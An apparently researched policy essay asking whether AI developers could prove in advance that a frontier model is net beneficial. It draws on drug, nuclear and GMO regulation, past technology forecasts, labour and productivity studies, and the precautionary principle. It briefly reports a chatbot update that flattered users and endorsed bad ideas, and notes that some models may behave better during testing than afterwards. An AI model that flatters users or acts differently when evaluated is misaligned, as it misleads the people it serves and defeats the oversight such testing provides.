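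The test may still have discouraged applications, because a company that expects a refusal has no reason to apply. A reform on 1 October 2025 removed the three criteria for field trials. In March 2026, the environment agency approved a trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first since the act came into force. The timing suggests that the criteria had deterred applicants, though one approval is weak evidence. A researcher at NIBIO, a Norwegian research institute, said the change had made trials somewhat easier and that he hoped to plant gene-edited lettuce in a field.

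A further problem is that Norway's act was meant to weigh good against bad but has mostly given the country a second chance to refuse products. Under its agreement with the EU, Norway may be stricter than the EU but not more permissive. Great social benefits therefore cannot overcome an EU ban, while a product that the EU considers safe can fail in Norway for lack of benefit. The environment ministry told Bioteknologirådet that benefits could offset a small environmental risk if someone applied for release in Norway alone, but such applications are mostly for field trials, which no longer go through the Norwegian test.

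The evidence is also poor. The questions are mainly about negative effects, applicants complain that they require documentation nobody can provide, and Bioteknologirådet often finds that it has too little information to judge. The test has been easiest to satisfy for narrow medical uses. For trials of some gene therapies, the Norwegian Medical Products Agency accepted the standard EU form without a separate assessment of social benefit. Norway has since dropped the criteria for clinical trials too.

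Norwegians disagree about whether to keep what remains. In a report the government published in 2023, a committee supported all three criteria but wanted to combine them into one ethical judgement. Parliament voted in May 2025 to keep the criteria, according to GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against GMOs. In June 2026, ten of the fifteen members of Bioteknologirådet recommended abolishing them, arguing that they added little to the EU's checks and discouraged research. The other five replied that the criteria gave Norway democratic control over a technology whose effects go beyond health and environmental risk. All fifteen agreed that the criteria would need clearer definitions if kept.

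### Why some of these tests work

The table sets out how the three more successful regimes limit what an applicant has to show.

| | US medicines | UK radiation | EU chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator judges | A drug for the uses on its label | A class of practice, such as one reactor design | A described use of one substance |
| Benefit | A measured effect on a disease | Energy, climate and economic gains | Losses avoided by continuing the use |
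| Comparison | Usually a placebo or an existing treatment | Other power sources and earlier reactors | Stopping the use or switching to an alternative |
| Main harms | Side effects in patients | Radiation, waste and accidents | Illness and environmental damage from exposure |
| After approval | New warnings, further studies or withdrawal | Review on new evidence, with power to order a stop | Expiry unless renewed, with earlier review possible |

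A narrow unit helps because it leaves fewer effects to estimate and fewer shared uncertainties, but it isn't enough. Norway also judges one organism at a time, yet its officials and applicants have never settled what counts as a benefit to society. A Norwegian applicant therefore doesn't know when it has shown enough, whereas a drug company knows before a trial starts what result it needs, such as longer survival, and can stop arguing once it has that result.

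Applicants can finish the work because they make a fixed comparison and check a short list of harms, so they don't have to imagine every possible world or injury. Regulators can reasonably accept less certainty at the start because they can withdraw approval later. If a drug turns out to damage the heart, the FDA can withdraw it to protect everyone who has not yet taken it. Withdrawal is much less useful when the product can spread or copy itself, or when society has reorganised around it.

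These regimes show that benefit can sometimes be proved before a release. They are weaker evidence against Mowshowitz's claim about technologies with wide effects, because each regime leaves most of those effects out of its test. The British test is a partial exception, since Defra considered climate, jobs and energy security, but the decision approved one kind of reactor that resembled others. Nobody had to show in 1950 that nuclear fission as a whole would make the world better, which would have been very hard given nuclear weapons.

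### An FDA for AI

In 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked the US Senate for an FDA-like system that would weigh the risks and benefits of large AI deployments. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus later welcomed a proposal by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would review frontier models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days may be enough to check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it is far too short for a trial of the model's effects on employment or education, which the proposal does not ask for. Hassabis accepted testing before release but left out the weighing of risks and benefits that Marcus admired in the FDA.

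Carpenter and Ezell compared conditions in frontier AI with those that make the FDA effective. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, each strengthening the other. Companies run better tests because the regulator can refuse the product, and the results give the regulator good grounds when it does refuse. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the regulator's trust for the next application.

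The first difficulty is deciding what the regulator would approve. A drug on sale contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI model can change after it is tested, as GPT-4 did when it gained plug-ins, and companies other than the developer can train it further or build it into their own software. These companies may know too little about the model to test it properly, and the developer may not know what they have done with it.

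Regulators would also lack agreed endpoints. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group critical of large technology companies, pointed out that there is no consensus on what efficacy means for AI and no clear evidence of specific benefits. It considered this a good reason to regulate, because regulators could demand such evidence and so force companies to say what their products are for. That would work for a tutoring program, whose maker could choose exam results as the endpoint. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that any single endpoint would leave out most of them, and if regulators used a long list of endpoints, they would again have to find a way to add up the results.

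There is no settled endpoint for danger either. In July 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the White House's new process for evaluating frontier models. Officials had examined models, held them back and then let companies release them, but Cato argued that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Drug companies, by contrast, can read what kind of trial the FDA expects.

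The list of known harms is also less complete for AI than for drugs. Toxicologists know that many medicines strain the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that people can name some possible harms from AI but can't give their probabilities, and that others may not have occurred to anyone. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, tend to try the attacks they can imagine. Similarly, none of the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis included a large enough fall in house prices.

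Two further conditions are that officials can monitor developers and can keep a rejected product out of use. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and ethics boards, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 people to examine banks in 2022. AI developers face no comparable oversight, though the enormous amount of computing power they need for training may help officials find them. A rejected drug can be stored safely, whereas someone may steal or copy a rejected model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin before training, when a regulator would have the least evidence of benefit. They don't rule out an FDA for AI, and they expect that better tests and new institutions could supply some of what is missing, as happened with drugs over several decades.

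Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), arguing that successful technical regulation needs a causal theory that connects a test to what will happen later. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because Newton's laws relate deceleration to force. Drug trials similarly rely on biology and pharmacology to choose patients whose reactions will resemble those of future patients. Deep learning, the method behind all recent frontier models, however, adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, and researchers cannot say which features of an input the model uses.

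They give the example of a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. The toy could get a perfect score by refusing every request with that word, and then tell a child how to make a bomb if the child asks without using it. A bigger test would make this failure less likely, but the regulator could not rule out another accidental pattern. Mathematical verification would avoid the problem, but for large models, proving even simple guarantees, such as that every sentence starts with a capital letter, takes an infeasible amount of computation.

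The contrast with medicine is somewhat exaggerated. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a randomised trial can show that a drug helps even if its mechanism is unknown. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have unexplained side effects, and say only that regulators rely on the best theory available. A trial mainly needs participants who resemble the people who will take the drug. AI developers can sometimes meet an equivalent requirement. For example, a hospital can test scan-reading software on the kind of scans the software will later receive, and the FDA already authorises such products.

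For a general-purpose model, the sample is much harder to get right. People invent uses that the testers never considered, attackers search for inputs that the tests missed, and some models may behave better during testing than afterwards. So the argument of Stanovsky and colleagues is strongest for the broad releases that a net-benefit standard would cover. It also concerns only the first half of the estimate, predicting what a model will write. Even a perfect prediction of that would not show how the model's answers will affect wages or public debate.

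*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) reports an argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency pushed companies to find out. If so, regulators who wait for a science of AI evaluation before demanding evidence may wait a long time, because the demand is what leads companies to fund the science. This argument is persuasive for particular uses of AI, where researchers already know how to run a trial, but less so for effects on a whole society, because no incentive can give a company a second society to use as a control group.

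The delay would also have drawbacks. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. This assumes that the model would bring large net benefits, which is what the developer would have to show. The paper also argues that large companies would survive the wait better than start-ups and university laboratories, which is a familiar criticism of drug regulation.

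### Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute offered a different precedent for its pause, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California. Recombinant DNA was a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. In the summer of 1974, leading biologists had asked colleagues for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, because they feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met the following February to decide how the work could resume.

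The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and did not ask whether genetic engineering would be good for society. Participants estimated the hazard of each kind of experiment and matched it to a level of containment. For riskier work, scientists would need sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

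The institute credits Asilomar with enabling huge progress in biotechnology. That may be right, but the conference is a much better precedent for a pause with a safety test at the end than for the sentence about positive effects. The participants reached agreement in under four days, partly because they were discussing hazards that a laboratory could contain. They were also mostly scientists with an interest in resuming the work, and critics complained that the public had little say in which questions they left out. The wider questions came up again when companies wanted to put modified organisms into fields and food, and Norway's 1993 act was one attempt to answer them.

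## Attempting the estimate for a general-purpose technology

To show that a general-purpose technology will be net positive, a developer has to forecast how people will use it and how society will change as a result. People made many such forecasts about the telephone and the internet, and researchers have since checked how they turned out.

### Old forecasts about the telephone and the internet

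Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, published the best-known of these studies in 1983. He collected what people had predicted about a technology and compared it with what happened, a method he called retrospective technology assessment. He and his students searched official documents, technical publications, speeches by government and business leaders, and marketing literature, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*. They found 186 predictions about the telephone, spanning 65 years.

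Pool sorted the predictions into types, and *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) later reused them. Some predictions only described how people would use the telephone, some also described how that use would change society, and some went straight from wide adoption to social change. A net-benefit case needs to describe both the use and its social effects, because a regulator can't judge a claimed effect without knowing how the product is supposed to cause it.

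Some forecasts about the telephone's use were very good. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors that wires would run from houses and shops to a central office, which would connect any two of them, and that cables would one day join the offices of different cities. The prediction that the telephone would defeat crime, which was much less accurate, came from journalists and reformers rather than from the telephone's developers or the police. Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together, as Bell did when he worked out what his invention could do and who might pay for it.

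The consequences were harder to foresee, partly because they went in opposite directions. The telephone made skyscrapers practical, since messengers no longer had to carry every note up and down in the lifts, but it also let businesses and families move to the suburbs. A forecaster in 1880 could have correctly predicted that the telephone would both concentrate cities and disperse them, and still would not have known which effect would be larger.

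Later forecasters had the same trouble. The historian Jill Lepore reviewed predictions that experts made in 1968 about 2018. She concluded that inventors had produced most of the expected machines, but the consequences differed wildly from what the experts had anticipated, as The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) reports. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control distant computers almost as widely as they used the telephone, but he admitted, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess".

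Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that forecasts from 1967 were about 80% correct for computers and communication and less than about 50% correct in all other fields. He credits the higher accuracy to steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. AI developers can use similar trends to predict what their next model will be able to do. But Albright scored forecasts of innovations, and a forecaster could be 80% accurate about those while knowing very little about whether they will do good.

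Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the internet from the American press of 1993 to 1995. They did not grade them, because most were too vague to measure. The gradable ones tended to be about numbers. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 300 million users by the end of the decade, and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000. The true figure for 2000 was roughly 400 million, so Cerf was fairly close. *Time* magazine's board of economists came much closer to forecasting net benefit when it predicted that the internet would "transform nearly everything, mostly for good", but thirty years later there is no agreed way to judge whether it was right.

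Experience with a technology helps less than one might expect in predicting its effects. Between 2005 and 2011, when the web was already part of daily life, researchers asked technology experts what the internet would be like in 2020. Their retrospective, Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), notes that the experts had vastly underappreciated the internet's effects on people's intelligence and emotional condition. A net-benefit estimate for a chatbot would have to include these kinds of effects.

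Pool was modest about forecasting. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool's example of three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Pool would predict the third, but would also predict that he was wrong, because there was a 60% chance of one of the others. A developer that presents its most likely scenario as its forecast can also be more likely to be wrong than right.

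### Collingridge's dilemma

Poor forecasts matter more if mistakes are hard to correct later, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that they usually are. While a technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) illustrates this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, with Collingridge's own example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but they could not have anticipated air pollution or the demand for oil. These problems are now obvious, but whole cities depend on cars.

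People sometimes foresee a harm. In 1925, two years after leaded petrol went on sale, public health experts warned that it would poison people. They were right but could not yet prove it. American officials found no good grounds for a ban, and motorists in Algeria could still buy the fuel until 2021.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this still requires forecasting. Monitoring and flexibility cost money, and a developer can't sensibly decide how much to spend on them without some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for measuring air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks the dilemma exaggerates our ignorance, because knowledge is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the first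 cars had been, because people had decades of experience with driving.

Two episodes at OpenAI show how this works for language models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. It later explained that its pre-release tests had looked good and that users who tried the update had seemed to like it. The update was easy to reverse because the previous version still existed. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, only fifteen months after its release, so many users protested that the company restored it to paying customers within days.

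### Whether hindsight settles the question

Historians should find it much easier to estimate a technology's net effect afterwards than a developer would in advance. Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at Arizona State University, doubts that even historians can do it. In Slate's *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* (2011), he considers railways, which destroyed much of the ecology of the American Midwest, and Facebook, which helped protesters during the Arab Spring. He thinks we generally can't say rigorously whether such technologies were good or bad.

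The car shows why this is difficult. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year by the World Health Organization's estimate, and exhaust fumes and climate change add to the harm. The benefits include ambulances, access to jobs that people could not otherwise reach, cheaper goods and the freedom to travel. Economists could put a value on many of these harms and benefits, but the bigger problem is describing the world without cars to compare them against. Cities might have built more tramways and houses closer together, or engineers might have invented some other vehicle with its own dangers. That world has become harder to describe with every decade since Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

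Allenby goes somewhat too far, though. Hardly anyone doubts that anaesthesia has done more good than harm, or that leaded petrol did the reverse. Most people would also judge electricity to be net positive, even though nobody has added up its benefits and harms. People can agree in hindsight when either the benefits or the harms are overwhelmingly larger. Many would judge the car to be net positive too, but someone who puts great weight on climate change could disagree without getting any fact wrong.

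The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an essay on his website The Technium, that nobody can prove a technology safe in advance, so we should try new technologies at once and keep testing them in use. He gives the example of early cars, whose testers worried about exploding engines and failing brakes. Traffic jams, smog and suburban sprawl appeared only once millions of people were driving, so no test of a single car could have revealed them. Kelly quotes a 2005 study which found that experts can make plausible forecasts for specific, mature technologies, such as a nuclear reactor or a particular drug, but that the power to transform society comes from many technologies interacting. This distinction fits the record of the regulators who already require proof of benefit. But Kelly's remedy works only if the harm is limited enough for society to learn from it.

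### A ledger for language models

Anyone assessing language models has much better data than Bell's contemporaries had. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the models released in 2025 have been net positive for Americans, compared with a world in which the 2024 models had remained the best available. Many of the newer models could work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The developer would have to estimate each major effect and add the estimates together.

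The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, meaning value beyond what they paid for it. In an online experiment, people chose between keeping their AI tools and giving them up for a month in exchange for money. The average user wanted $98. Multiplying that by twelve months and about 82 million adult users gives roughly $97 billion.

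This is a large benefit, but the estimate compares having AI with having none, which is the wrong baseline for the regulator's question. It also measures what one person would lose by giving up AI while everyone else kept it, and TikTok looked beneficial by that measure too.

The method in *PRISM-X* (2026) would come closer to valuing one release. Participants talked to four AI assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each, under rules that encouraged honest bids, as in the TikTok study. If one assistant were last year's model and another the new one, the difference between their bids would show how much value the new one added. A developer could run this experiment before release. But people can enjoy a conversation that is bad for them, as OpenAI learned from its flattering update.

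Bids also leave out effects on prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform where an AI agent helps people choose products. Shoppers gain because they see more products and choose among them with less distortion, but sellers respond by changing their prices. Shoppers as a group can end up better or worse off than without the agent, depending on which products the platform offers. A shopper who likes the agent never sees the prices sellers would have charged without it.

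A gain for buyers may not be a gain for society. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates AI buyers choosing between two sellers. In the simulation, a buyer who pays less for the same purchase gains exactly what the seller loses, so a regulator who counted only consumer surplus would record a transfer of money as a benefit. Developers could run such simulations before release, although the totals depend on the values and costs that the researchers choose.

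**Productivity and final output.** Some of the best evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They didn't compare developers within the same week because those who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. Adopters and their matches showed no difference in trend before adoption.

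Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total increase to 140%, and adding the newest agents, which work alone, brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. The completion tools raised releases by about 10% and the interactive agents by 20%, which accounts for the whole increase. The newest agents therefore seem to have added a lot of activity but few releases.

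Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production, with equal weights assumed for simplicity, this gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

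where Y is output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If X doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. A developer that measured coding speed before release and assumed that society would gain in proportion would be badly wrong.

An increase in output doesn't establish a benefit, either. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in those apps' total use during their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to discover them; the data don't show which. The study also excludes software that companies build for themselves and measures quality only indirectly. Its percentages are averages for people who chose when to adopt, and some may have adopted because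 they were about to start a big project.

A randomised trial avoids that last problem. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial was small, and the tools soon improved. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, the estimates suggested a speed-up, but the intervals still included no effect. Many programmers were also unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, and finding people for the control group gets harder as the tools become more useful.

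**Jobs for young workers.** Using millions of American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The decline began in late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates were also rising quickly then, and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. They tried to remove such influences by comparing workers within the same firm. This may not fully remove them, because a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it cuts anyone else.

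Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. In the first version of their paper, also from 2025, the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both results could be correct, since the Danish study mainly covers people who already had jobs, while the American decline could come from employers hiring fewer beginners.

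A relative decline is also weak evidence about total employment. If two occupations each have 100 young workers and five move from the exposed occupation to the other, employment in the first falls by about 9.5% relative to the second (95 against 105), although total employment is unchanged. The movers may still be worse off if they earn less or learn less, but a regulator could not count the 9.5% as lost jobs.

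**Misuse and other harm.** Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Such reports are good evidence that these attacks happen but a poor guide to how often, because companies that look harder find more misuse, and developers have no records from people who run downloaded models on their own computers. The group would probably have attacked some of the same targets without AI.

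OpenAI's figures on distress have a similar problem. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some and harmed others. To estimate the net effect, a regulator would need to know how many people it helped and how many it harmed, and OpenAI's count doesn't show either.

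The table shows when evidence for each part of the ledger could become available.

| Effect | Before release | After release | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to users | Bids in a trial | Spending, and studies of people who stop | The value of a whole country going without |
| Productivity | Timed tasks | Finished products and their use | What people would have made instead |
| Employment | Which tasks the model can do | Payroll and hiring records | The total effect, with no comparable economy lacking AI |
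| Misuse | Tests of dangerous abilities | Detected incidents | Undetected misuse, and attacks that would have happened anyway |
| Public debate | Experiments on persuasion | Surveys of trust and belief | AI's share of a change with many causes |
| Effects decades away | Scenarios | Early signs, at best | Nearly all of the effect |

Adding up the parts that have numbers would cause further problems. People value AI partly because it helps them at work, so adding consumer surplus to productivity gains would count some benefits twice. Misuse and lost opportunities for beginners are measured in different units. The developer would also have to put a number on the effect on public debate or leave it out.

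It can at least calculate how large the missing harm would have to be to change the answer. Spread over roughly 265 million American adults, $97 billion is about $1 per person per day. If the average adult would pay a dollar a day to be rid of AI's bad effects on public debate, trust and skills, those effects would cancel the entire measured benefit to users. Other people's use of TikTok imposed a loss on the average user of $79 over four weeks, or almost $3 a day. That figure comes from students and a different product, so it can't be transferred to AI. But it suggests that side effects of this size are quite possible, and the evidence in the ledger does not rule them out.

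### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think that the last row of the table is a problem for any attempt to judge an action by its total consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that any act that affects who is born has consequences that spread through all later generations. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so we can learn very little from them about whether the act will turn out for the best. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users certainly affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born.

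The usual reply is that the remote effects cancel out. The woman's descendants could just as easily have included someone who prevented a war. If we have no more reason to expect good surprises than bad ones, their expected value is zero, and we can decide based on the effects we can foresee.

This reply works for expected value, but it doesn't help a developer who has to show confidence that the total is positive. Remote effects that average zero still add uncertainty, as effects on public debate did in the earlier example. If we instead add independent remote effects with a standard deviation of 20 to that example's mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the chance of a positive total falls from 97.7% to about 54%. Under a rule that requires confidence, no action with large remote effects could pass, including sparing the woman. Supporters of the standard therefore have to restrict it to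 foreseeable effects or a limited period, which seems reasonable, or ask only for a positive expected value.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts the reply for cases like the bandit's, where the possible good and bad surprises mirror each other, and calls this simple cluelessness. She calls it complex cluelessness when we have specific reasons to expect the remote effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is paying for mosquito nets, which save children from malaria and may also change the size of the future population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. These arguments don't mirror each other, so it would be arbitrary to treat them as cancelling out.

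Releasing a frontier model looks much more like the mosquito nets than like sparing the woman. Faster research could produce both cures and weapons. Cheap expert advice could make citizens more independent, while control of the best models could give a few companies or governments unusual power. One way to represent this doubt is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single set. If a release has a positive expected value under some of them and a negative one under others, the developer can't show that the release is positive even in expectation.

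The same doubt applies to withholding the model, since that also changes the distant future. Cluelessness is no reason to think that the model will do harm. The developer fails a net-benefit standard only because it has the burden of proof.

### How much of "never" survives

For a narrow use, such as software that reads hospital scans, "never" is false, though Mowshowitz was talking only about technologies with wide effects.

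Whether a developer can show that a single model is net positive depends mostly on the baseline for comparison. A developer could plausibly show that a cheaper and more accurate version of an existing model is an improvement, using bids from users, timed tasks and tests for dangerous abilities. It would also have real data on misuse and jobs from the earlier version. This approach gets weaker as the model gains new abilities. Economists could not have used GitHub data from before 2025 to predict what autonomous agents would do to software, and they still can't tell whether anyone wants the extra apps. After a year of staged release, a developer might be able to defend a favourable verdict on the effects it can measure, but it probably couldn't defend one on the other effects.

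A developer could probably never prove in advance, with high confidence, that a general-purpose technology as a whole will be net positive, because the developer could not remove the uncertainties that many of its effects share. People can eventually agree that such a technology is net positive, as most now do about electricity, but that agreement came after generations of living with it.

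## Deciding who bears the burden when the estimate is uncertain

A developer probably can't prove in advance that a general-purpose technology will be net positive, but its critics can't prove the opposite either. Both would have to forecast the same effects on wages, public debate and later generations. When neither side can make its case, the model stays in the laboratory if the developer has the burden of proof and goes on sale if the critics have it.

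### The precautionary principle and its critics

The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. This doesn't require a developer to prove anything. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that uncertainty about whether AI could cause human extinction does not excuse governments from regulating it, and that international law already obliges them to act.

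The Wingspread Statement, produced by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, is a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The harm need not be serious or irreversible. The Future of Life Institute's sentence about positive effects is stricter in one respect, because a developer that proved its model harmless would still have to prove it beneficial.

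In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including the precaution. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It would have cost over $200 million a year, and might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. But regulation that makes people poorer may also make them less healthy. If every $7 million of cost leads to one extra death, the most pessimistic estimate he cites, the new limit would have caused almost 30 deaths a year. At $50 million per death, it would have caused four. Sunstein did not endorse any of these figures, but they only have to be plausible for the strong form to forbid both the old limit and the new one.

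The same problem arises with AI, since releasing a model could help fraudsters and withholding it could delay a cure. Sunstein also wrote that the strong form seems to impose "a burden of proof that cannot be met". Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the letter two decades later. Sunstein thinks the principle looks workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, deaths from the lack of a good drug are easier to overlook than injuries from a bad one, because the people who die waiting may never have heard of the drug.

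The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that favours stronger regulation, replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Saving energy, for instance, can replace some offshore oil wells and carries no appreciable risk. This is a good answer where a safe substitute exists, as it does for someone who can keep using an old chatbot while waiting for a new one. It is a weaker answer for a patient waiting for a drug that the new model would have helped to discover, who may have no other treatment.

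The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more general reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Some defenders of the principle had already pointed out that precautions should be proportionate to the threat and need not be bans. Steel agrees but thinks this is not enough, because even a mild precaution can do harm. He therefore divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Each version of the principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what to do in response. A precaution is consistent if the version that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the consistent precautions.

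Steel uses the example of a carbon tax. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which he considers catastrophic. The tax might cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which is expensive but not catastrophic. A version of the principle that applies only to catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

For AI, whether a precaution is consistent therefore depends on which harm the regulator names. A regulator that restricts anything that might plausibly cost lives also has to restrict delays to medical research, but a six-month delay is much easier to defend if the regulator restricts only what might plausibly cause extinction. Critics could still object that a careful developer's pause could let a reckless one take the lead, and whether that objection succeeds depends on how much evidence the regulator requires. So Steel's reply is more useful to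 people who fear extinction than to people who fear propaganda.

Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that Steel never says clearly what makes a harm catastrophic, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also worried about counting the same harm two or three times. For example, scientists might lower the standard of evidence for harm out of caution, and regulators might then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report. Under a net-benefit standard, a regulator could make this mistake by using a pessimistic forecast and then demanding 95% confidence.

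### Could a pause pass?

A pause is also an intervention with wide effects on society, so it seems fair to ask whether anyone could be confident that those effects would be positive. The letter included no estimate of them, and making one would be difficult.

The pause proposed in 2023 would have left GPT-4 on sale, so its main drawback would have been delaying any benefits of later models by at least six months. Its benefit would have depended on what researchers and governments did with the time. Laboratories might also have stored up data and computing power and then made a larger jump, or secretive developers might have caught up with open ones. An indefinite pause is even harder to assess because someone would have to decide when it ends, an issue Aaronson raised.

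Postponing a model's release mostly postpones its effects. If nobody can be confident whether those effects are good or bad, nobody can be confident that postponing them is good, unless the delay itself makes the model safer or teaches people something important.

A pause can be described as either preserving the status quo or changing it, so the status quo can't settle who has the burden of proof. A supporter might say that a pause keeps things as they are and so needs no proof. But in March 2023 laboratories were training larger and larger models, and stopping them would have required an agreement or a law. Someone who wants to give the developer a heavier burden needs a different reason for it.

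### Information and irreversible harm

One reason to put the burden on the developer is that it knows more. It can run tests that outsiders can't, and it has the training records and customer usage logs. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to verify their claims. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer could win by withholding information.

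But this advantage covers only some of the evidence. OpenAI knows far more than any economist about how its models behave, but not about how employers will respond to them. The argument from information is therefore strong for dangerous abilities, safeguards and misuse, and weak for employment or public debate. It also supports only half of the burden of proof, because it is a good reason to make the developer produce evidence, but not to rule against the developer when honest evidence is inconclusive.

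Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a narrower replacement for the strong form of the precautionary principle. Under his version, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor buys an option. Regulators can usually still allow a delayed release the next year, but they may be unable to undo one they have already allowed.

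Delay can also do irreversible harm, because a later release cannot bring back a patient who died waiting. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) acknowledges that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time only moves forward. The case for delay therefore depends on whether it keeps open a valuable choice that release would close.

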